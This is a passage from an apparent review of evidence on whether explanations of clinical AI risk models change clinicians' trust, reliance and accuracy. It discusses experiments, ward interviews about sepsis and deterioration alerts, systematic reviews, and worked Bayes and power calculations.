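Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students, who did the same task, partly avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were correct only on cases the AI also got right. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students (P = 0.037). But someone who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the rashes it got wrong would also count as deferential.

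The physicians were also less independent when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Among those who received written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 points higher when they saw its answer first. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group.

DHInsights reported that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had written explanations, which is a sizeable benefit. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with a written explanation.

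### Comparing the model's reasons with one's own

Xu, the lead author, says the groups differ because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the same explanation to form an opinion (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, extends this to less experienced clinicians, who may also treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

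This account can also explain why people with the same job react differently, if they have different reasons in mind. Participants in the ultrasound study listed the features behind their own estimates. Each person used about eight different features over the 65 images, and the choices varied widely. An explanation that pointed to one part of the skull would therefore match some people's reasoning and not others'. One participant found it confusing that the model sometimes used the back of the skull and sometimes the front. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that such mismatches lowered some participants' trust, though they did not test this.

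The same process appears in interviews about a real risk model. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 people in China, most of them doctors. Thirteen worked in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics. AICare uses a neural network to estimate the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman expecting more than one baby will give birth early. It shows how the risk has changed over time and how much weight the model gives each measurement, along with a short summary written by a language model.

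Each participant judged five real patients with AICare and five with a plain table of the records. They were more confident with AICare (3.71 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.29). The researchers compared accuracy for eight participants at one hospital, who made 29 correct judgements out of 40 with AICare (72.5%) and 25 out of 40 without it (62.5%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody saw the predicted risk without the reasons, so the extra confidence may have come from the prediction itself or the clearer layout rather than the reasons.

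In the interviews, a senior kidney specialist described using the system as "a process of verification and comparison". She wanted to see whether the data supported her own line of thought. Others described what happened when the reasons differed from theirs:

- One doctor, who usually watched albumin and potassium, noticed that the model gave weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this had opened up her thinking and that such a difference would send her to the medical literature.
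- Another distrusted the model because it gave a high rank to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, where she thought this contradicted accepted knowledge.
- The written summary named digestive disease as a risk factor for a patient whose record showed none. A doctor who saw this said that nobody could trust a conclusion that contradicted common sense.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that visible reasons strengthen trust when they are medically plausible and quickly destroy it when they are not. They base this on what people said afterwards, since the study did not measure trust before and after each surprising reason. The digestive disease was a plain mistake that anyone could confirm from the record. The other two cases look much more alike, because in both the model used a measurement that the doctor did not expect, and nobody established that it was right about sodium or wrong about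 cystatin C. One doctor found the unexpected measurement plausible enough to look into, and the other did not.

A comparison doesn't have to end in accepting or rejecting everything. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, the sepsis experiment with the ranked list of treatments, the clinicians thought aloud as they considered the AI's advice. The researchers deliberately chose moments when the AI recommended something different from what most clinicians had done for similar patients. From the recordings, they identified four patterns:

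| Pattern | What the clinician did |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Made every decision without being influenced by the AI |
| Consider | Accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Negotiate | Followed some parts of a recommendation and adjusted or delayed others |
| Rely | Accepted some part of the recommendation every time |

For example, the AI recommended more fluid and more of a drug to raise blood pressure for a 39-year-old woman with diabetes and poor kidney function. A clinician who negotiates might give the fluid and hold back the drug. A study that recorded only full agreement would count this as a rejection, although the AI's advice had affected half of the treatment.

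The SHAP chart raised the clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a bare recommendation. It also raised their confidence but did not seem to affect how often their choices matched the AI's. One possible reason is that the chart, like the explanation in the dosing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, gave reasons for the patient's group and not for the treatment.

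### When familiar reasons mislead

Comparing reasons can catch a model's mistakes only if strange reasons accompany wrong predictions more often than right ones. Bayes' rule shows how much a strange reason should worry a doctor:

$$\text{odds of error after a strange reason} = \text{odds of error before} \times \frac{P(\text{strange} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{strange} \mid \text{right})}$$

Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Its reasons look strange to a particular doctor for 25% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones:

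| Reasons | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Chance that the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange | 20 | 8 | 29% |
| Familiar | 60 | 12 | 17% |

When the model's reasons look strange, the chance that its prediction is wrong rises from 20% to 29%, which may justify another look at the patient. But over 100 predictions, a doctor who gave the opposite answer whenever the reasons looked strange would reject 20 right predictions to avoid 8 wrong ones. That doctor would be right 68 times, compared with 80 for a doctor who always followed the model. Familiar reasons offer little reassurance, since they lower the chance of a mistake only from 20% to 17%.

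The ultrasound model was often right for unfamiliar reasons. One participant complained that it used a part of the skull where people can't see anything useful by eye, but added that perhaps the algorithm could. The participant may well have been right, since the model's average error was less than half the participants'. The explanation method, rather than the model, can also produce strange reasons, as it probably did in some cases in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues.

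An AI's mistakes are more dangerous when the reasons given for them are familiar, because recognizing those reasons makes a doctor more confident. Xu and colleagues give an example from the lay people's task, in which the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma. The written explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Such asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and this mole did look somewhat irregular. The language model had been given the wrong prediction and wrote an explanation to fit it. Explanations produced this way tend to cite textbook reasons whether the prediction is right or wrong.

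Doctors can be misled too. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. Across all explanation types, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

A risk model's reasons can also look familiar because the model has left something out, like the kidney failure in the invented infection example. A doctor in the AICare study pointed out that the system cannot detect swelling or a subtle change in a patient's mental state, which clinicians can notice only by looking at the patient.

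When the asthma fault in the pneumonia model came to light, doctors could also explain how the odd pattern had arisen, so they could see what was wrong with the model. This is a stronger check than finding a mismatch between the model and a doctor's expectations, which leaves open whether the model or the doctor has missed something.

### Do experienced clinicians benefit less?

If clinicians check explanations against their own knowledge, those who know a task best should gain least from an explanation and be hardest to mislead. Evidence that they gain least is limited. The study most often cited for it, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), is another experiment on image diagnosis. It compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but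 have less training in reading them.

Each physician read eight X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Arrows on half of the X-rays pointed to the place that supported the diagnosis. The advice was always correct. The analysis covered six of the eight cases. Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (P = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (P = 0.12).

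The title's claim about non-experts rests on one of these results being statistically significant and the other not. That doesn't show that the two groups responded differently, and the main analysis didn't test for a difference. The radiologists also had less room to improve because they were already right about 90% of the time. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help them too.

"Accuracy" here again meant only agreeing with the suggested diagnosis, so a physician who accepted every suggestion without looking would have scored 100%. The arrows made non-radiologists more likely to accept good advice, but they might have done the same for bad advice. Gaube and colleagues warn about this possibility because physicians in their earlier experiment with the same X-rays often failed to reject wrong advice.

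Other studies found that specialists benefit. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 10 lung cancer specialists and 10 less specialised doctors predicted whether treatment would control real patients' cancer, first alone and then with a risk model and SHAP explanations. Among patients whose cancer was controlled, the specialists correctly identified 68% alone and 83% with the tool, while the other doctors identified 77% and 90%. The study did not test the model's predictions without explanations, so the gains may have come from the predictions rather than from SHAP.

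In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate when they saw explanations in the terms they use themselves than when they saw only the AI's diagnosis. In the experiment on blood products for surgery, senior clinicians responded to explanations more strongly than fellows did. Experience evidently does not make explanations useless, at least when they use the reader's own medical terms.

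Evidence that experience protects against mistakes is somewhat better, but it comes mainly from studies of image reading. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions hurt the performance of inexperienced radiologists much more, but they also misled very experienced ones more than half the time. The medical students in the skin study deferred more than the physicians did.

For risk models, the evidence is only suggestive. Zhu and colleagues had usable screen recordings of nine people with more than five years' experience and three with less. The senior group inspected points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for the junior group, and moved more often between past trends and current results. They describe the seniors as testing the model's logic and the juniors as using the model to organise their own analysis.

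The accuracy figures show the same pattern. With AICare, five senior clinicians got 20 of 25 judgements right, compared with 14 without it, while three junior clinicians got 9 of 15 right, compared with 11. But a difference of two answers among the juniors is almost no evidence, and mouse movements don't reliably show what a clinician is thinking. A senior clinician may check more out of habit, or because the unfamiliar chart takes longer to read.

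Years of experience are probably too crude a measure, because clinicians need to know the particular task to compare a model's reasons with their own. A sonographer with 20 years' experience has never had to estimate a fetus's age by eye, and many primary care physicians seldom see a skin lymphoma. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues that tested AI predictions without explanations. It also found that clinicians reacted very differently from one another and that years of experience did not predict how.

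Specialties may respond differently to an explanation partly because its form suits some of them better than others. Obstetricians make many decisions according to the week of pregnancy, and one in the AICare study found the system's written advice hard to use because it was too general. She wanted the risk at fixed points, such as 28 and 34 weeks. The three obstetricians rated their trust in the system at 4.4 out of 7, while the eight kidney clinicians at the regional hospital rated theirs at 5.5. However, three people are too few to represent a specialty, and the obstetric model was also less accurate. Professions may differ too. In the study by Brown and colleagues, physicians rated explanations as more important than nurses did.

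### One display for everyone?

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these differences. Xu and colleagues want systems to adapt to the user, with more caution for lay people and more detailed evidence for clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues prefer to look for explanations that most clinicians read the same way, for example by linking them to guidelines or training people to use them. They argue that reactions may vary because the explanation fits clinical reasoning poorly, which a better design could fix for everyone.

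Hospitals would have trouble tailoring displays to groups such as trainees and consultants, because neither job title nor years of experience has reliably predicted who benefits. Adapting the display to each decision looks more practical. Xu and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for their own diagnosis first, then showing a brief reason if the AI's diagnosis matches and fuller evidence, including findings that point the other way, if it doesn't. Clinicians would then have their own reasons to compare with the model's, provided they hadn't seen its score before giving their diagnosis.

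## What do clinicians who use risk models on the ward base their trust on?

Clinicians who use risk models on real patients mostly say they trust a model because its warnings have fitted what they saw in their patients. They also mention colleagues who vouch for it and tests of its accuracy. Many understand little of how the model works. Most of the evidence comes from interviews about three warning systems in American hospitals, which differ in how much users could see:

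| System | What it warns of | What users saw | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Deterioration in hospital | A green, yellow or red circle beside each patient's name | On a separate page, one click away |
| TREWS | Sepsis | An alert and a list of measurements | Stars beside the most important measurements |
| Sepsis Watch | Sepsis | Nurses saw a coloured card for each patient, and doctors got a phone call | None |

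Interviews can show what clinicians credit for their trust, which is not necessarily what produced it.

### A warning built from nurses' worries

Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant who had used CONCERN for one to six months. CONCERN estimates risk from signs that nurses are worried, such as how often they record vital signs and write notes, and which words they use. Clinicians can click through to a page that shows the relative importance of five groups of inputs for that patient, the nursing records behind them and a graph of how the prediction has changed since admission.

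The clinicians wanted global and local explanations. They asked which phrases counted, how many notes the model used and which reading had turned a circle yellow. The page answered some of these questions, but some clinicians still understood the system poorly. Schwartz and colleagues think this may be partly because staff were busy during the pandemic and had few chances to learn about CONCERN in person.

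The clinicians judged CONCERN's accuracy mainly by comparing the colour with their own impression of the patient. They trusted it more when the two agreed and less when they didn't. One nurse said that a green circle for a worrying patient could damage that trust. Others treated the colour as one piece of information among many and weren't bothered by an occasional mistake. Some expected to rely on such systems more at night, when they cover patients they don't know.

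One nurse felt good about CONCERN because its predictions had matched whether patients later improved or got worse. A physician said a colleague's story of catching a deteriorating patient early would matter a lot, and another wanted a published study. Nobody asked for an accuracy figure until the interviewer raised the subject.

Agreement with a clinician's own judgement is a poor test of a model. Suppose a nurse correctly judges whether a patient is deteriorating in 80% of cases. One model is right in 90% of cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the nurse's. It agrees with the nurse in 74% of cases, because both are right in 72% and both are wrong in 2%. A second model is right in 80% of cases and makes the same mistakes as the nurse, so it always agrees. A nurse who judged the models by agreement would prefer the second, although it can never correct the nurse's mistakes.

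CONCERN is especially prone to this problem because nurses supply its inputs. A worried nurse checks vital signs more often, the extra checks can raise the score, and the red circle then seems to confirm the worry. This is useful to a doctor who hasn't seen the patient, but the nurse learns little from it. Some nurses said they had changed or would change what they recorded to make the score match their own view, which would make agreement even weaker evidence that the score is right.

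Knowing the model's inputs also helped one nurse find a possible weakness. This nurse writes one note at the end of every shift, whatever has happened, and so doubted that the frequency of notes could predict deterioration.

The clinicians may have held back some criticism, because they knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team.

### Stars that few users had time for

TREWS users gave even less weight to the model's reasons. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at an American community hospital who had all used the system for at least six months. The software used a form of occlusion, with the population average as the comparison, to choose which measurements to star, but users saw no numbers or ranking.

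The clinicians had little time to explore such features. Most could not say how TREWS differed from the hospital's previous alert, which applied fixed thresholds, and some wrongly assumed TREWS did too. The clinicians did not think understanding the logic behind a particular alert would change their decision. This surprised Henry and colleagues, who had expected limited understanding to be a barrier.

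Users said they came to understand the system by watching how it behaved with different types of patients. Many had started using it because a colleague or head of department endorsed it, or because they had seen how the developers built and tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether it had been tested on patients like their own. Clinicians also valued being able to question the developers and adjust the sensitivity of the alerts.

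Some circumstances made TREWS easier to trust. All the clinicians compared it favourably with the previous alert, which had caused some frustration, partly by repeatedly flagging patients whose diagnosis was already clear. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers changed TREWS to send an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. By then a doctor could check the warning by examining the patient, so the model's reasons were less necessary. Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. Their answers included trial evidence and having dismissed an alert for a patient who later proved to have sepsis.

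Clinicians evidently thought TREWS alerts were worth checking even though most did not lead to a diagnosis of sepsis. Over two years at five hospitals, the system produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they judged.

Like the CONCERN study, this one has a possible source of bias, because its listed affiliations include Bayesian Health, a company that develops clinical AI. Henry and colleagues also caution that other hospitals may be less receptive to a new system.

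### Trust in a model without reasons

The emergency department of Duke University Hospital began using Sepsis Watch in November 2018. The system's model is a neural network that updates each patient's risk every hour. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020), clinical leaders were willing to give up interpretability for a higher positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The leaders thought the reasons for a prediction mattered little because the treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever its cause.

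Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watch the cards on a tablet. When a patient is at high risk or already meets the criteria for sepsis, a nurse phones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat.

The developers tried to earn trust in other ways. They ran the model silently for three months while clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases. Doctors and nurses who had helped design the system recommended it to colleagues, and the nurses who would use it received in-person training. After the launch, staff received weekly reports on the number of alerts and how many patients got the recommended treatment on time. Hospital leaders responded to statistics, while frontline staff gave more weight to individual patients' cases. The team presented the system as a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its presentations, so staff might have judged the same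 software differently under another name.

Staff also had a one-page "Model Facts" sheet that resembled a drug label. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reproduces it. In a six-month test at the hospital, the model had a 0.943 chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without. The sheet warns against using the model in intensive care without further tests and states that the model gives no rationale for a high score.

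These efforts worked better with nurses than with doctors. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses trusted Sepsis Watch because they had seen it identify patients correctly. One had recognised flagged patients when they later arrived on the nurse's own unit. The doctors trusted it less and remembered its mistakes. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Several said they would trust the system more if someone told them about cases it had caught that they had missed. Some wanted to know why it made a prediction, and the nurses couldn't tell them.

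Neither the doctors nor the nurses were shown why the model made its predictions, so the lack of an explanation alone cannot account for the doctors' lower trust. The doctors had less training on the system, the calls interrupted their work, and they already considered themselves good at spotting sepsis. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop the system, compared with one of the seven doctors.

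Sendak and colleagues also report that nurses began, without anyone having planned it, to read the patient's record before phoning so that they could present the whole case and answer questions. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanations but model outputs do not. The nurse was in effect preparing a clinical explanation for each call, much like the written ones that made doctors more willing to accept advice about blood products. So Sepsis Watch does not cleanly test whether doctors will act on a prediction given without an explanation.

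### How much can one clinician learn from experience?

Personal experience gives a clinician only a small sample. At the threshold for a high-risk card, about one in five patients flagged by Sepsis Watch had or would develop sepsis (a positive predictive value of 20%). A doctor who gets 20 such calls should expect 4 to be right. By chance, about one doctor in five would see 2 or fewer and might conclude that the system is half as good as it is. The hospital's records of every alert give a much better estimate of the system's accuracy than one doctor's memory.

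Clinicians also get misleading feedback. If a warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. Sendak and colleagues describe this as a problem for updating the model, and it also makes it harder for doctors to learn from the outcomes they see. Missed cases are hard to notice too, because a nurse who watches only the flagged patients may never hear about the others.

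Staff may have trusted Sepsis Watch too much at first, but observations and records of use suggested that they adjusted over time. One emergency doctor noticed that a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour after each time the doctor ordered blood cultures, a test for infection in the blood, and guessed that the order affected the prediction. The guess was plausible, because the model's inputs include what clinicians have already done for the patient. The doctor could have learned this at once from a short list of the inputs instead of from repeated phone calls.

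### Two explanations of the same alert

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* that explanations help to establish trust at first but matter less as users gain expertise and become familiar with a tool. They base this on interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care.

*Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* offers some support for the first half of the claim. Clinicians interviewed before the launch of a sepsis alert wanted to learn how developers had built the model and which factors went into its predictions. The second half fits what TREWS users said after months of use. But none of the 14 Australians had used an AI-driven tool at work, and each was interviewed only once, so they were describing how they expected their trust to develop.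 No study has followed the same clinicians from their first alert through extended use.

Rahman and colleagues also tested what happens when explanations conflict. They showed the 14 experts a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger a hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, two post-hoc methods each listed the three factors that had contributed most to the prediction. Both predictions were correct.

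| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| First patient | Ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm first | Left that vital sign out |
| Second patient | Listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm | Listed it too, but at a different rank |

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently because they measure different things about the model, as SHAP and occlusion do. They can also divide the credit differently between inputs that change together. When a patient struggles to breathe, for instance, breathing speeds up and oxygen falls, and either measurement could get most of the credit. A single method can also be unstable. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* warns that SHAP can shift the credit from one such input to another after developers retrain a model.

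The disagreement did not bother the experts much, as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 considered accurate predictions more important than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if its explanation was poor, and then find out what was wrong with the patient.

This attitude is reasonable when the response to an alert is to examine the patient. The examination is the same whether the alert is attributed to the patient's breathing or blood pressure, and it will reveal more than either list. A faulty explanation does not make the prediction wrong, since both methods explain a prediction the model has already made. A nurse who ignored every alert with a doubtful explanation would miss patients who needed help.

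The experts judged only correct predictions. Relying on an alert to be accurate is risky on a ward, where nobody knows whether it is correct when it arrives. Explanations are supposed to help clinicians find out, but if two explanatory lists conflict, at least one is an unreliable guide to what drove the prediction. Rahman and colleagues say researchers should next test predictions that conflict with clinicians' own reasoning.

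The reason for a prediction also matters more once staff start treatment. If a nurse is deciding whether to call for breathing support or for fluids, a list of factors that leaves out the crucial vital sign could lead the nurse to call for the wrong one. Three of the experts warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

On a ward, the software would probably show only one list, so staff would not know that another method disagreed. The hospital or developer would have to choose the method, and could easily favour one whose results look familiar. One neonatal specialist found one method's list more sensible because it fitted what the doctor already believed. A clinician in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* likewise approved of a SHAP chart because its top factor was the one they would have guessed. If a hospital chose a method this way, the explanations would agree with its doctors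 but give little protection against mistakes that the doctors and the model share.

### Can proof of performance replace sight of the model?

Doctors already rely on many things they cannot explain, such as laboratory tests, an example Sendak and colleagues give. Doctors know how often a test detects a disease and how often it gives a false alarm, but they often don't know how the laboratory produces the result. They trust the result partly because regulators check that such tests are reliable. On this view, a hospital should treat a risk model the same way and spend its effort on testing, as Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

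Some of the 20 people interviewed for *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* took a similar view of software that recognises rare diseases from photographs of faces. One would trust it, like a new heart drug, if a good randomised trial supported it. Another pointed out that many expert clinicians are black boxes too, and that trainees can hardly explain how they reach a diagnosis. But others wanted to know how the software worked and whose photographs its developers had used. The interviewees had helped to design such tools or worked with them, and the software analyses images, so their views are only a rough guide to what ward staff think about risk models.

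Evidence of how well these models perform is starting to appear. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares patients before and after two emergency departments began to use another sepsis model. Deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of patients who got the full recommended treatment rose by 5 points. The study had no randomised comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could account for some of this. A better outcome would also reflect both the model's accuracy and the work of the nurses who pass on its alerts.

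Reading about a model's accuracy may not make clinicians rely on it more, since GPs who read about QCancer's accuracy gave its scores about as much weight as GPs who didn't. The ward interviews suggest that staff more readily believe figures that involve patients and colleagues they know.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug has the same ingredients in every hospital, while a risk model's accuracy depends on how each hospital treats patients and records data. The pneumonia model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma because of how hospitals treated them. More testing can address much of this problem. The Model Facts sheet instructs hospitals to test Sepsis Watch on their own patients before using it, and *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a later evaluation of the model in four emergency departments of another health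 system.

Accuracy figures cannot tell a doctor whether an alert contains new information. A laboratory result usually does, but a risk model often uses facts that the doctor has already taken into account. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that alerts are four times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without:

$$\text{odds after the alert} = \frac{1}{4} \times 4 = 1$$

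Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance, which is right if the alert is independent of what the doctor already knew. But if the alert went off only because the doctor had ordered blood cultures, the chance should stay close to 20%. The 20% already includes the suspicion that led the doctor to order them, so raising it to 50% would count that suspicion twice.

To avoid this mistake, the doctor needs to know which inputs led to the alert, but not necessarily the whole formula. Proof that a model performs well can therefore replace seeing the model when someone is deciding whether the hospital should use it, but it is a weaker substitute when a doctor has to combine one prediction with other knowledge about a patient.

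### Explanations in live use

We can't tell from the three warning systems how much explanations add, because the hospitals, staff and models all differed. A fair test would give some clinicians the prediction with an explanation and others only the prediction, during real care. A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no field study from 2025 or 2026 that did this, though one may exist elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis in intensive care, counts 64 studies that reported an explanation method. Few of them linked the explanations to what clinicians did or to the models' use with real patients.

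*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study in which 180 nurses and 107 doctors and other providers assessed 362 live alerts from a sepsis warning system. Thirty per cent of the nurses said an alert had changed how they managed the patient, compared with 9% of the providers. Researchers could use the same method to compare alerts with and without explanations.

CONCERN would suit such an experiment. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a trial that randomises groups of patients rather than individuals. Comparing units with and without CONCERN can show whether the whole system helps patients. To measure the explanation's effect, the researchers would also need units where staff see the coloured circle but cannot open the page that explains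 it.

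## How strong is the evidence?

The evidence comes from surveys, interviews and experiments with written cases; no known field trial has tested explanations themselves. It is strong enough to show that clinicians like explanations and that explanations do not reliably protect them from wrong advice, but too weak to rule out modest benefits. Very little of it concerns transparent models.

### Ten studies of trust

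For a 2024 review, Rosenbacke searched for studies that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust in AI. The search ended in March 2023, and 10 of 778 articles qualified. Five found that explanations raised trust, three found no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation.

| Participants | How researchers measured trust | Effect on trust |
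|---|---|---|
| 10 physicians, brain scans | Five-point survey | Higher |
| 295 physicians, AI in general | Five-point survey of intention to use | Higher |
| Clinicians (number not given), antibiotic resistance | Clinicians' own reports | Higher |
| 31 pathology professionals | Seven-point ratings and interviews | Higher |
| 86 radiographers | Ten-point ratings | Higher |
| 13 radiologists, knee scans | Six-point rating of confidence | None |
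| 223 physicians, chest X-rays | Seven-point ratings | None |
| 2 physicians, breast cancer | Score based on impression and confidence | None identified |
| 24 physicians and pharmacists, cancer treatment | Interviews | Varied |
| 41 physicians and pharmacists, chemotherapy | Five-point ratings and interviews | Varied |

A count like this gives a study of two physicians the same weight as one of 295. At least three of the five positive results are also weak evidence that explanations create trust. The survey of 295 physicians found that those who saw AI results as more explainable were more inclined to use them, but this is a link between ratings, as in Diprose's survey. In the pathology study, 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, but people tend to agree with such statements. The antibiotic study did not clearly report how it measured trust.

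Only three of the ten studies used patient records or similar data, as risk models do. One reported higher trust, and two reported mixed effects. Rosenbacke rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten studies.

### Bigger reviews, small studies

Later reviews cover more studies, but most of those studies are small too. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of clinical decision support, most of them from 2023 and 2024. More than 80% used post-hoc explanations. The median number of participants was about 16, and only nine studies had 30 or more. Clinicians' views of the explained systems were positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none.

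The survey's section on models that are interpretable by design covers only two studies. One tested a tool that estimates the risk of complications after surgery. The tool combined additive models with random forests and showed the top three factors behind each prediction. Physicians assessed risk better with the tool, but they did not see a whole model. The other study compared several kinds of explanation for clinicians who treat neurological disorders. The clinicians rated decision trees as the most explainable, but higher explainability ratings were associated with worse performance.

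*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined how 82 user studies measured their results. About 30 measured trust, mostly with rating scales or other closed questions. Most research teams wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. Studies may count agreement with "I trust the algorithm", "the explanation increased my trust" or "I would follow this advice" as trust, so a half-point rise on one scale can't be compared with a half-point rise on another.

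Only 2 of the 82 studies measured reliance under Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' narrow definition, willingness to hand control to the machine. About ten others measured whether people changed their judgement or agreed with the system, which is closer to what reliance usually means. Even counting these, researchers asked about trust more than twice as often as they measured reliance.

These studies also rarely showed how a whole model worked, and 69 of the 82 explained only individual predictions. Just one asked health experts to inspect a model and remove faulty parts, as the doctors in Münster did. Yet the best-known success of a transparent model, the discovery of the asthma fault, came from that kind of inspection.

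### Why reviews sound more positive than experiments

Reviews that count favourable opinions can report those opinions accurately even when explanations don't change clinicians' decisions. The survey by Gambetti and colleagues describes a study in which explanations of a model that predicts a dangerous heart rhythm made clinicians more confident but did not change their decisions. In another study, on skin cancer images, explanations raised 116 clinicians' confidence and trust but did not make them significantly more accurate. The survey correctly classes clinicians' perceptions in the skin study as positive, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the explanations improved diagnosis.

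Clinicians may also be unable to report how an explanation affects them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which the form of the explanation influenced radiologists' trust and reliance, largely without their awareness.

The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Someone who gets an explained prediction usually does better than someone who gets no help, but the prediction may deserve most of the credit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separated the two effects by pooling 33 controlled studies from many fields. All of them measured the share of yes-or-no decisions that people got right. The results are in standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups by the spread of individual scores:

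| Explained predictions compared with | Participants | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Predictions alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, predictions with explanations raise accuracy by about 8 points compared with no aid, but by only a little over 1 point compared with predictions alone. Even the smaller gain may be an overestimate, because it was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no detectable difference. These figures are not specific to clinicians, who may respond differently.

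The image diagnosis review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* mixes up the two comparisons. It counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions with explanations. One of the 23 is the experiment with neurosurgeons, who gained 6 percentage points over unaided reading, but the heat maps accounted for less than 1 of those points.

Reviews also leave out some of the best-controlled experiments. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 studies because they used simulated AI. The imaging review excluded an experiment with 92 radiologists from its main analysis because researchers had designed the explanations by hand. In that experiment, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Both exclusions are reasonable for a review of working software, but simulation lets researchers control exactly when the advice is wrong.

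Results are less encouraging when researchers look for protection against errors. In the imaging review, trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, but only 2 of the 6 that directly tested safety found a benefit. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, 11 of 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. One of those 11 deliberately included incorrect recommendations. It found that explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, which counted both the good advice they accepted and the bad advice they rejected. But the review also lists it among three studies in which reliance was sometimes linked to over-reliance or other biases.

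### How many clinicians does a study need?

A small study that finds no difference may simply have missed one. *Power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose clinicians make the right decision in 75% of cases with a bare prediction and 80% with an explanation. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is:

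$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.20\,]}{(0.80 - 0.75)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$
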